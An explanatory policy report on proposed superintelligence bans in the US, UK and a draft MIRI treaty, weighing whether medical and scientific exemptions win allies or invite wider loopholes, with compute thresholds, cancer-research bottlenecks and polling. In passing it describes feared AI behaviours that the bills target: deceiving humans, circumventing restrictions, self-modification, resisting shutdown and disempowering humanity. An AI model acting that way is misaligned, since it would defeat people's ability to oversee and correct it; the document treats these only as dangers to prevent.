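# Medical and Scientific Exemptions in Superintelligence Bans: Winning Allies or Inviting Wider Exemptions

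## What a carve-out is, and what current superintelligence bans leave permitted

A superintelligence ban is a law or treaty that forbids building artificial intelligence that outperforms humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Supporters argue that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that one with unintended goals could disempower humanity or wipe it out. Campaign groups, AI researchers and a few legislators have proposed bans since 2025, most of them for a single country and one as a treaty led jointly by the United States and China. None of them is in force.

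Nearly everyone who proposes a ban also wants to keep AI for medicine and science, the uses opponents tend to bring up first. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced an American bill in September 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, called it a profound mistake. ITIF (2026) argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research. Medicine also suits an exemption because much medical AI does one job, such as reading scans or predicting the shape of a protein, and is nowhere near outperforming humans at everything.

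A carve-out, or exemption, is a clause that permits something the ban would otherwise forbid. Supporters claim that exempting medical and scientific AI wins over companies, patient groups and legislators who would otherwise oppose a ban. Critics claim that lobbyists can widen the exemption until the ban forbids very little. Both could be right, because the first claim is about the vote on the law and the second is about the years after it.

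### Three ways to leave an activity permitted

A superintelligence ban can leave medical AI permitted in three legally distinct ways. It can define what is banned so that medical AI falls outside the definition, exempt medical AI explicitly, or let an official issue permits. An old example from legal philosophy, a town that forbids vehicles in its park, illustrates the difference. If the council defines a vehicle as something with an engine, the rule doesn't cover bicycles. The council can also exempt ambulances, which the rule would otherwise cover, or let the park warden issue permits.

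A scope limit restricts a ban through its definition of the banned systems. If the law forbids only systems that outperform humans at most tasks, a hospital needs no permission to use software that only reads X-rays, because that software falls outside the definition. Any dispute is about what the system can do.

A categorical exemption lifts the ban for a named field or activity, such as "AI for medical research", even when the system is one the law would otherwise forbid. A court or regulator then has to decide whether a given project counts as medical research.

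A law can leave exceptions to be decided after it passes by setting up a body to grant them, either case by case or for whole classes of activity. Legislators may name fields as examples or leave the choice entirely to the body. Nobody has a right to an exception until the body grants it, so disputes are about what the officials decided and on what grounds.

A politician who promises that a ban will not touch medical AI could mean any of these. Current texts rely mostly on scope limits, and two add a power to authorize.

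### Definitions that leave medicine outside

The best-known and shortest text is the Statement on Superintelligence, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its single sentence asks for a ban on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI able to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The first signers included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist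 who also signed, said it was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures.

The sentence contains no exemptions. Medicine appears only in the accompanying announcement, where the institute contrasts superintelligence with controllable AI tools for particular problems in health, energy and education. Campaigners call this alternative "tool AI". The Statement has no legal force, so nobody has had to define the boundary between a tool and a superintelligence. People drafting bills do have to define it, and they have done so in quite different ways.

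The proposed British ban defines superintelligence by its power over the state. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in the House of Commons. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the central definition, which covers systems that can seriously damage British security because they are able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The definition includes no comparison with human intelligence and no measure of computing power. A drug-discovery model, however good it is at chemistry, falls outside it because it cannot displace or circumvent the authorities.

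Sobel treated medicine the same way in Parliament. He said that AI promised vast benefits for science and medicine, "but superintelligent AI is different", describing it as an entity in its own right and other AI as a tool. Pinsent Masons describes a ban backed by criminal offences, with controls on precursors to superintelligence and a duty on the government to seek a global prohibition, but mentions no exemption for medicine or research. The precursor controls leave some doubt about how much medical AI would fall outside the ban, because they would cover more systems than a ban on superintelligence alone.

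Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, define superintelligence by comparison with human ability. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released with their announcement on 3 September 2026, defined it as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition included any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The text they unveiled on 23 September sets a higher threshold. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also uses "exceeds" and does not mention matching.

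Both versions have a second test, which a system can meet regardless of how it performs compared with humans. In the summary, the test was whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. In the September 23 text, it is whether a system could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

The summary would have made it a crime to develop a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, which is roughly what the industry calls artificial general intelligence. Because the later text drops the word "match", such a system falls outside its main definition, though other parts of the bill may still cover it. The earlier wording drew criticism on the day of the announcement, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who in 2023 had urged the Senate to create an AI agency, came out against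 the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) wrote that he could accept a temporary pause, even one of several years, but thought a permanent, unilateral ban went too far.

Neither the summary nor the description of the full text in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists an exemption for medicine or research. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs". This is a limit on the bill's scope rather than an exemption, so it protects medical AI only while that AI stays below the bill's thresholds.

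All of these definitions are based on what a system can do, not what it is for, so a superintelligence built purely to cure cancer would be as illegal as one built to trade shares.

### Compute limits and warning signs

Both bills and the proposed treaty also restrict systems that fall short of superintelligence, because their drafters want to stop development before anyone has built the dangerous system. These restrictions could affect medical and scientific projects. If the bans covered only superintelligence, medicine would hardly need an exemption, because no hospital today depends on a machine that outperforms humans at nearly everything.

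ControlAI says the British bill would monitor and restrict the precursors to superintelligence. The Sanders-Casar bill covers AI below superintelligence in two ways. The first is a temporary pause on "advanced" AI, which the section-by-section summary defines by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, with a threshold of 10^25. According to Stan, the pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

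The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and names six such traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a hostile opinion article that quotes the bill, gives the first as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The list also includes getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call adds the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, or to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. One trait is enough to ban a system, and the ban covers developing, possessing, funding or deploying it, even inside a company.

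Reason, a libertarian magazine generally opposed to regulation, objects that current AI already meets the bill's definition. Its argument relies only on the bill's text and the sponsors' press release, in which they wrote that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If the sponsors are right, the general-purpose models that doctors and scientists use would be illegal too, and the bill has no medical exemption for them. A specialised biology model could be banned on other grounds, since skill at designing useful molecules may bring some skill at designing harmful ones. Casar's statement that the bill would not pause all AI is still accurate, because systems below the compute line with none of the six traits would remain legal.

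The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, relies much more on compute. Its draft treaty of November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets two thresholds. The Strict Threshold is 10^24 operations, and no one may train a system above it. Between that and the Monitored Threshold of 10^22, a developer needs approval and the coalition's authorities watch the run. Smaller runs are free. The thresholds lie well below those in the American bill:

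| Operations used in training | MIRI draft treaty | Sanders-Casar pause |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring | Not covered |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | Not covered |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | Prohibited | Not covered |
| 10^25 and above | Prohibited | Paused until the new department has staff and rules |

The two texts differ on the third row. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The treaty would bar anyone from training either model afresh, while the American pause would cover neither, though the ban on precursor traits would apply to them as it would to any other system.

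The treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. In practice, each performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so sixteen would reach 10^22 operations in about eighteen days and 10^24 in about five years. A university group with a small cluster could therefore train modest medical models without asking anyone, but a company that wanted a very large model of human biology could not.

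Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI capabilities among the treaty's drawbacks. They chose low thresholds because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and because better algorithms get more out of the same compute every year. Negotiators could change the thresholds, and so could the parties once the treaty was in effect. The limits apply to new training. People could keep using existing models, such as one a clinic was already running in 2025.

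### Permission from an authority

A compute threshold counts operations regardless of their purpose, so a training run on protein data uses up the allowance just as fast as a run meant to produce a better programmer of AI systems. Article IV(4) of the MIRI draft addresses this by letting the treaty's authorities grant carve-outs for medical technology and other activities deemed safe. Medical technology is a named example, and the list is open-ended.

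Under the clause, a company planning a large medical training run would need the authorities to grant a carve-out before it started. Under a categorical exemption, it could start without approval and defend itself later if an inspector questioned whether the work was medical.

For research, unlike training runs, the draft again uses a scope limit. Article VIII restricts work that advances toward superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify, and other research remains permitted. The restrictions, which Scher and colleagues call narrowly targeted, would at first apply to certain kinds of machine-learning research and might expand later. They would not affect a biologist studying tumours, but they might well cover a computer scientist working on more efficient training methods, even if those methods were first used in a cancer laboratory.

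The American bill also contains a power to authorize AI development, but through a general licensing scheme rather than a medical one. Once the pause ends, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing the product to the public. As far as the published descriptions show, medical and scientific developers would follow the same procedure as everyone else. The department could not license superintelligence for any purpose, because that ban is permanent. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone builds.

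The proposals, as their drafters and the press describe them, contain no categorical exemption, which is probably what most people picture when they hear that a ban "exempts medicine". The drafters instead define what is banned so that ordinary medical AI falls outside it. The MIRI draft and the American bill each also add an authority that can approve some of what the ban still covers.

### Where the proposals stand

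The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is before the Senate as S. 5493. Some employees at leading AI companies support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, but Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Even some groups that worry about superintelligence have not backed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors for taking the matter seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the current Congress in early January 2027.

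In an interview released on 11 November 2026, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" for the new Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might even attract Republicans. A ban that narrow would exclude most medical AI by definition, provided the bill defines recursive self-improvement. Reason points out that the present bill uses the term once and never explains it.

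Sobel's bill in Britain is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual MP introduced it rather than the government. According to Pinsent Masons, such bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. ControlAI describes a domestic ban as a first step toward an international agreement and says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bills.

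The MIRI treaty is still a proposal by researchers. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for it did not exist, and offered the draft as a goal, with a staged plan for reaching it. Its design depends on the United States and China acting together. Sanders has urged President Trump to agree with President Xi Jinping on limits to AI, including a ban on superintelligence. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

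## How campaigns use medicine and science to argue for a ban

Campaigners for a superintelligence ban say it would cost the public very little, because people could still have the medicines and discoveries they hope to get from AI. Their argument has three steps:

1. The benefits people want from AI are mainly cures, scientific discoveries and higher productivity.
2. Controllable systems built for particular tasks can deliver those benefits.
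3. A ban on superintelligence would therefore cost people little of what they want.

Opponents generally accept the first step of the argument but dispute the second. If controllable tools can't produce the cures, a ban delays them, and exempting today's medical AI doesn't make up for the delay.

### Tool AI as the alternative

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, gives the longest version of the argument in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He describes AI by three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). He wants to forbid systems that combine all three at or above the level of the best humans. He calls most of what remains tool AI. One example is AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that was extremely capable but could do only one thing.

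Aguirre thinks these tools can provide "(almost) everything humanity wants". He argues that medicine already has biologists and chemists, so it needs better instruments for them more than "a million digital geniuses" in a server farm. His main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which he says took a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. Estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25 operations, which would put AlphaFold near 2 × 10^20, far below the lowest threshold in the MIRI draft treaty.

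He also concedes that without superintelligence "it will take longer to get immortality and the cure to all diseases", which he calls "a real cost". He gives two reasons for accepting the delay. New treatments would be of little use if AI led to war or social collapse, and a delay is reversible, because humanity could still build superintelligence once it knew how to do so safely. He writes that almost everyone would still get the benefits. The exceptions are the people who would die before then, including many patients.

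Aguirre uses "tool" broadly, to include general systems at human level and "oracles" that answer questions on any subject but take no actions. He concedes that it may be hard to keep a very capable general system from becoming autonomous. He also doesn't assume that every narrow system is safe, and writes that an AI that is expert in virology should probably face stricter rules than its narrowness alone would call for.

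Shorter campaign statements usually don't mention the benefits that a ban might delay or prevent. In the press release for the Statement on Superintelligence, Hardin quotes the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who wants AI tools that "help cure diseases" and calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary". The historian Yuval Noah Harari also calls it unnecessary. In the same release, Yoshua Bengio said that frontier AI, the most advanced general systems, could "unlock solutions to major global challenges", and he discussed how to advance toward superintelligence safely. Unlike Moore, Bengio sees the prohibition as postponing a benefit.

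*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) draws the same contrast, between companies racing to replace people and controllable tools that "help create unprecedented health and prosperity". More than 900 people and 313 organizations have signed it, including Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, also lists trade unions and church leaders among the supporters. The promise about health is in the preamble, and none of the 33 principles exempts medicine. Two principles use medicine as a model for stricter rules. One says chatbots should be tested before release, as drugs are, and the other says AI that does a doctor's work should owe patients a doctor's duties.

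Alex Sobel, the sponsor of the British bill, relies on medicine even less. His article in The House, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published before he introduced the bill, argues entirely from national security and doesn't mention medicine. In his speech to Parliament, he mentions medicine to reassure listeners about what the bill would leave alone. But according to Pinsent Masons, he bases his case for a ban on the danger of a system that can improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown.

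### What limits cancer research

Leaders of AI laboratories often mention cancer when they describe what advanced AI could do. Emilia Javorsky (2026) argues in *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* that they misunderstand the problem, because cancer research lacks good data, fast ways of testing treatments and sensible financial incentives far more than it lacks intelligence. Javorsky trained as a physician and directs a program at the Future of Life Institute, so she writes as a campaigner as well as a medical expert.

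Javorsky points out that biology has no complete set of rules like those of chess, so a computer can't work out from first principles what a drug will do in a body, and someone has to measure it. Existing measurements are often poor. Hospitals designed their electronic records around billing, and she says that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate. An AI trained on this data also learns its errors. Animal tests don't solve the problem, since by her figure 97% of cures that work in mice fail in humans.

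Time is another limit. In Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, an interview with Tristan Harris, Javorsky explains why the COVID vaccines are a misleading precedent. People exposed to the virus show symptoms within about ten days, so trials can produce results quickly, and scientists had already been working on mRNA technology for more than a decade. Cancer can take decades to develop, and cancer trials often have to follow patients for five or six years.

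Even a drug that works may never reach patients. Halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI and validated in 2020, is still unavailable. Javorsky blames the market, because patients take antibiotics briefly and doctors hold new ones in reserve, so little profit is left to pay for trials. She also objects to how much private investors spend on building superintelligence, which was on course to reach about $540 billion in 2026, roughly 75 times the 2025 budget of the US National Cancer Institute.

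Some of her evidence is weaker than her argument. She says that cancer mortality has stayed largely flat while medical knowledge has grown exponentially, but the American Cancer Society reports that the US cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991. The growth of knowledge is also a poor test of what more intelligence would do. If there are more papers than anyone has time to read, and many of them are wrong, that could just as well be a reason to want a more intelligent system to read them.

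Javorsky's plan, in AI vs Cancer's *The Roadmap Forward*, has three parts. Funders should first support AI tools that already help, such as programs that predict whether a compound is toxic or spot tumours in scans. They should also expand promising areas of oncology, including early detection and cheaper cell therapies. The third part is to remove ten obstacles. She would have researchers publish failed experiments, insurers pay for results, and the drug regulator grant conditional approvals that it can quickly withdraw. She gives most weight to biomarkers, measurable signs in the body that show early whether a treatment is working. Reliable biomarkers could shorten trials from a decade to a few years, but proving them reliable would take at least one full course of the disease.

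Most of these reforms concern data, payment and drug approval, so a superintelligence ban would barely affect them. If Javorsky is right, cancer patients would lose little from the ban, which is step three of the argument. But her reasoning only partly supports step two. According to the roadmap, AI projects in oncology "will fail to meet their potential" while the obstacles remain, and that applies to the tools she recommends as much as to superintelligence.

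The roadmap also shows that tool makers are hard to separate from the companies racing toward superintelligence. Javorsky wants to redirect attention from Big Tech to the "true builders" of medical AI, but her list of builders includes Google DeepMind, its sister company Isomorphic Labs, and Microsoft Research.

### The claim that general systems will bring the cures

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out the opposing view in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He explicitly meant AI that does a biologist's whole job, including designing and directing experiments, rather than just a tool for analysing data. The AI he hoped for is close to Aguirre's "million digital geniuses".

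Amodei's essay anticipated much of what Javorsky later wrote. He accepted that experiments take time, that data are scarce and that clinical trials are slow. But he thought that a fairly small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, and that many more brilliant researchers would make many more such discoveries. He also expected intelligence to yield ways around bottlenecks over time. Better biomarkers would be one, so more intelligence may help with the problem Javorsky ranks highest.

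Other laboratory leaders have made looser promises. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September 2025, "Maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer", according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*. Ten gigawatts is about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. The world's AI data centers already draw an estimated 30 gigawatts, but they spread that power over many tasks, so Altman's guess remains untested. Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has said that "one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI". That is compatible with using only specialised tools such as AlphaFold, his company's best-known contribution to medicine.

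Daniel Castro, the president of ITIF, used the medical argument against the Sanders-Casar bill. He wrote that the benefits of advanced AI are "already tangible" while many of the worst risks are speculative, and that safety research should proceed alongside development. But those benefits come from existing systems, so they are little evidence of what superintelligence would add. Castro had better grounds for calling the bill a sweeping ban on future advances, because the summary Sanders and Casar had just released covered systems well below superintelligence.

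Castro also warned that a ban would give China a strategic advantage. This objection is separate from the dispute over tools, and even perfect medical software wouldn't answer it, because a lead over a rival country isn't among the benefits in step one.

### What each kind of AI has achieved

Specialised AI has taken at least one drug to a late-stage trial. Insilico Medicine, a company on Javorsky's list, used AI both to choose a protein to target and to design rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. In a 71-patient trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The company announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large study that usually precedes approval. The lead investigator expects approval to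 take three to four more years if things go well.

The timetable supports Javorsky. Insilico says it took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to choosing the molecule. Human testing began around the end of 2021 and will have lasted about eight years by the time of any approval. An AI that designed the drug instantly would have saved only the 18 months. Abhishaike Mahajan, who works for a startup that uses AI to develop cancer therapies, likewise argues in the interview *AI After Drug Development* that finding drug candidates isn't the bottleneck. But about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so an AI that better predicted which ones would work could save far more time than one that only designed them faster.

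General-purpose models have produced medical results too, mostly at an earlier stage. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a Google system built on the general model Gemini 2.0. The system proposed existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Many compounds that do this never help a patient, so the result is much weaker evidence than a clinical trial.

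Some systems are both general and specialised. In October 2025 Google and Yale University released C2S-Scale, which they made by further training Gemma 2, a general language model, on data from individual cells. It predicted that a drug called silmitasertib would, under certain conditions, make tumours easier for the immune system to detect, and experiments on human cells confirmed this. Aguirre expects developers to work this way, using part of their computation for general training and the rest for a narrow skill.

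A ban could allow the second stage but prevent the first. The largest C2S-Scale model is built on a version of Gemma 2 that has 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Google trained that version on 13 trillion fragments of text, which took about 2 × 10^24 operations by the standard rule of thumb. That is twice the MIRI draft's limit, so a laboratory could keep using the existing Gemma but would need an exemption to train an equivalent from scratch.

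General AI has done much more outside medicine. Javorsky agreed with Harris that AI could massively accelerate physics and mathematics, where the rules are known and a computer can often check the answer. Retraction Watch reported that in October 2026 OpenAI posted manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. For campaigners who promise "cures and science", the claim about science is therefore harder to defend with specialised tools alone.

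### If tools can deliver only part of the benefit

Step two of the argument is probably partly true. Specialised systems clearly help medicine, and slow trials limit what any AI can do. But general models are starting to contribute, and nobody can test what superintelligence would add. Gary Marcus, who opposes the Sanders-Casar bill, is sceptical of the laboratories' promises. He agrees with much of Javorsky's essay, but in *F Cancer* he says he thinks beating cancer will also require deeper forms of AI.

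Campaigners can make step two easier to defend by defining tools broadly, as Aguirre does. If human-level general systems count as tools, a ban gives up only what lies beyond them. But the ban then permits the systems closest to the danger, and Aguirre says only that tool AI is "probably, in principle" manageable. Javorsky's narrower tools are easier to control, but a ban that permits only those gives up more of the possible benefits. The bills differ on this point. A general system that only matched humans would have been illegal under the Sanders-Casar summary but could fall outside the British definition.

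Under either definition, the delay most harms people who are already ill. Javorsky's father died of oesophageal cancer about two years after his diagnosis. The five-year survival rate was 20% when he fell ill and 21.9% when she wrote her essay 14 years later. A treatment that arrives ten years late would be too late for most people with that diagnosis, so Aguirre's point that humanity can always build superintelligence later would not comfort them. Javorsky tells Harris that people dying today can't wait for a future genie. A patient who believed that general AI was close to producing a cure could make the same argument against waiting for the ban to end.

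Such a patient has good reason to ask for more than the ban allows. An exemption for software that reads scans would do little for someone whose best hope was a large general model trained on biology. If a general model found a promising drug, patient groups could fairly ask for bigger training runs or access to systems above the legal threshold. Campaigners who had said superintelligence was unnecessary for medicine would find this awkward to answer. Aguirre could reply that he had always acknowledged this drawback and thought the risk of catastrophe outweighed it, but how convincing that is depends on how likely one thinks catastrophe is. Sick people with a reasonable case can therefore press for a wider medical exemption even if no company is looking for a loophole.

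## What surveys show about banning superintelligence and wanting medical AI

A medical exemption can win votes only if some people oppose a superintelligence ban because they want medical AI. Surveys show that many Americans support a ban and that they have higher hopes for AI in medical research than in any other field. Neither finding shows how many opponents of a ban would support one that included an exemption.

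### How many people support a ban

The Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults alongside its Statement on Superintelligence. The polling firm Bryson Gillette conducted it between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", then said how its development should proceed. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 30% said nobody should ever develop it. The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), gives a total of 64% by including those who would wait until it is proven safe and controllable.

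Respondents also rated several approaches to advanced AI separately, so they could support more than one. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe had 64%. The match with the other 64% figure is a coincidence.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, polled voters on the Sanders-Casar bill within a week of its announcement in September 2026. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported temporarily pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence, while 25% opposed this. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. Common Dreams paraphrases the poll question instead of quoting it.

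At the end of that month, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about companies building superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy, and persuasion". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% were opposed. The definition mentions scientific research, so these voters had at least a hint of what they might lose under a ban.

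The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which polls on AI regulation, got much more varied results from a single sample. It asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. One policy would ban building AI systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" until research proved them safe. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. However, they preferred "regulatory guardrails", meaning compulsory safety and security standards for the most advanced models, to the ban by 66% to 21%.

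YouGov polled 2,344 adults in Britain for ControlAI in early 2025. According to a Slashdot summary of Perrigo's *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* (2025), 60% supported banning "smarter-than-human" models and 87% supported making developers prove their systems safe before release. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* reports that 73% wanted to halt the quick development of superintelligence.

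| Pollster | Date and sample | Policy or question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI | Early 2025, 2,344 UK adults | Ban smarter-than-human models | 60% in favour |
| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute | Sept–Oct 2025, 2,000 US adults | Never develop superhuman AI, or only once proven safe | 64%, including 30% "never" |
| AIPI | June 2026, 1,007 US likely voters | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
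| AIPI | Same voters | The same ban, or guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
| Data for Progress | Sept 2026, over 1,300 US likely voters | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette | Sept 2026, 1,000 US registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

### Why the results differ

Support for a ban depends most on the answer options. AIPI put both pairs of options to the same people, and at least 42% of respondents chose the ban over no regulation but didn't choose it over guardrails. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its analysis of the survey, AIPI concludes that voters were rejecting an unregulated industry more than calling for prohibition. It found the same pattern with data centers: a local ban got 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative came with guardrails.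 A poll that asks only whether people support a ban can't show this difference, which matters because opponents in a legislature will nearly always have a milder bill to offer.

However, the ban in AIPI's question is much wider than a ban on superintelligence. It would forbid even modest improvements to existing systems, including those doctors use. Someone could reject that and still want to ban superintelligence. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. So the 21% is weak evidence about support for the narrower bans that campaigners propose.

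People are also less willing to condemn AI in general than superintelligence. Days after the Future of Life Institute's survey, a University of Wisconsin team asked 2,519 American adults whether it was wrong to create AI regardless of the potential benefits. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49.5% disagreed and 26.5% agreed. The survey introduced the topic by describing self-driving cars and photo apps, and listed medical research among AI's uses.

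Conditional wording raises support because people with different aims can agree to it. Someone who never wants superintelligence and someone who expects it to be safe in three years can both choose "not until proven safe". In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the condition accounts for more than half of the 64%. AIPI's 82% has the same weakness, and its agree-or-disagree format tends to inflate agreement. The Sanders-Casar ban, by contrast, is permanent. Data for Progress found 68% support for it, but asked about the ban and the temporary pause together, so a voter who wanted only the pause might still have said yes.

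The sponsor's influence is harder to measure. Hardin reports that Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". The other 95% include about 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes, and people with no firm view. AIPI, which has a sister advocacy group, stressed the popularity of guardrails, but a group that wanted a ban could have put the 63% in its headline.

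None of the figures in the table comes from a university. Each pollster wrote its own question, so nobody can separate the effect of the sponsor from the effect of the wording. Academic pollsters have asked about regulation in general, and their results are close to the campaigners'. In March 2026, 74% told Quinnipiac University that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, compared with the Future of Life Institute's 73% for heavy regulation. News organisations have found more caution about going further than regulation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

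### What people want from medical AI

The clearest evidence that Americans value medical AI comes from a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Between 17 February and 20 March 2026, it asked a representative sample of 1,330 adults what impact they thought AI would have over the next ten years on the country and on seven areas. Annenberg's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 57% expected a positive effect on "medical research and discoveries". Only 17% expected a positive effect on the United States overall, and 42% expected a negative one.

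The center asked about six more areas in June and July. Of all 13 areas, medical research was the only one where optimists outnumbered pessimists, according to Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Democrats and Republicans were equally hopeful about it, at 57% each. Views differed more by age and experience with AI. Among people aged 65 and over, 63% expected a positive effect, compared with 43% of those under 30. Among frequent AI users, 72% did, compared with 31% of people who had not used AI in the past month.

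Americans are less enthusiastic about AI in their own treatment. For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March 2026. In health care, 43% said AI would do more good than harm and 45% said it would do more harm than good. Even if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, 81% would still want both the AI and a human to read their scans, while 14% would want only the human and 3% only the AI.

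Part of the gap between the two surveys comes from the answer options, because Annenberg's respondents could say that the effects would be equally good and bad, and 18% did. Discovering a drug is also different from treating a patient, and only 17% of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to help mental health and well-being. An exemption for "medical research" would therefore probably be more popular than one for "AI in health care", although the second covers many of the narrow tools that are easiest to defend on safety grounds.

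King's College London and the polling company Focaldata surveyed 2,093 UK adults from 24 to 30 March 2026. Of these, 15% said they had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service, and 10% said they had used one for mental health support instead of seeing a trained professional. These people mostly use general-purpose models, which an exemption for specialised medical software might not cover.

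The Future of Life Institute's survey is unusual in asking about both medicine and stopping development. For "expert-level AI", which matches skilled professionals and can diagnose and treat patients as well as specialist doctors, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop it. For superhuman AI, 58% called "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason. Ending death is a much stranger promise than curing diseases, so the difference between these figures doesn't show how much less people want cures from a superhuman system. Still, the survey found that most Americans see a medical reason to build superhuman AI, which the institute wants to prohibit.

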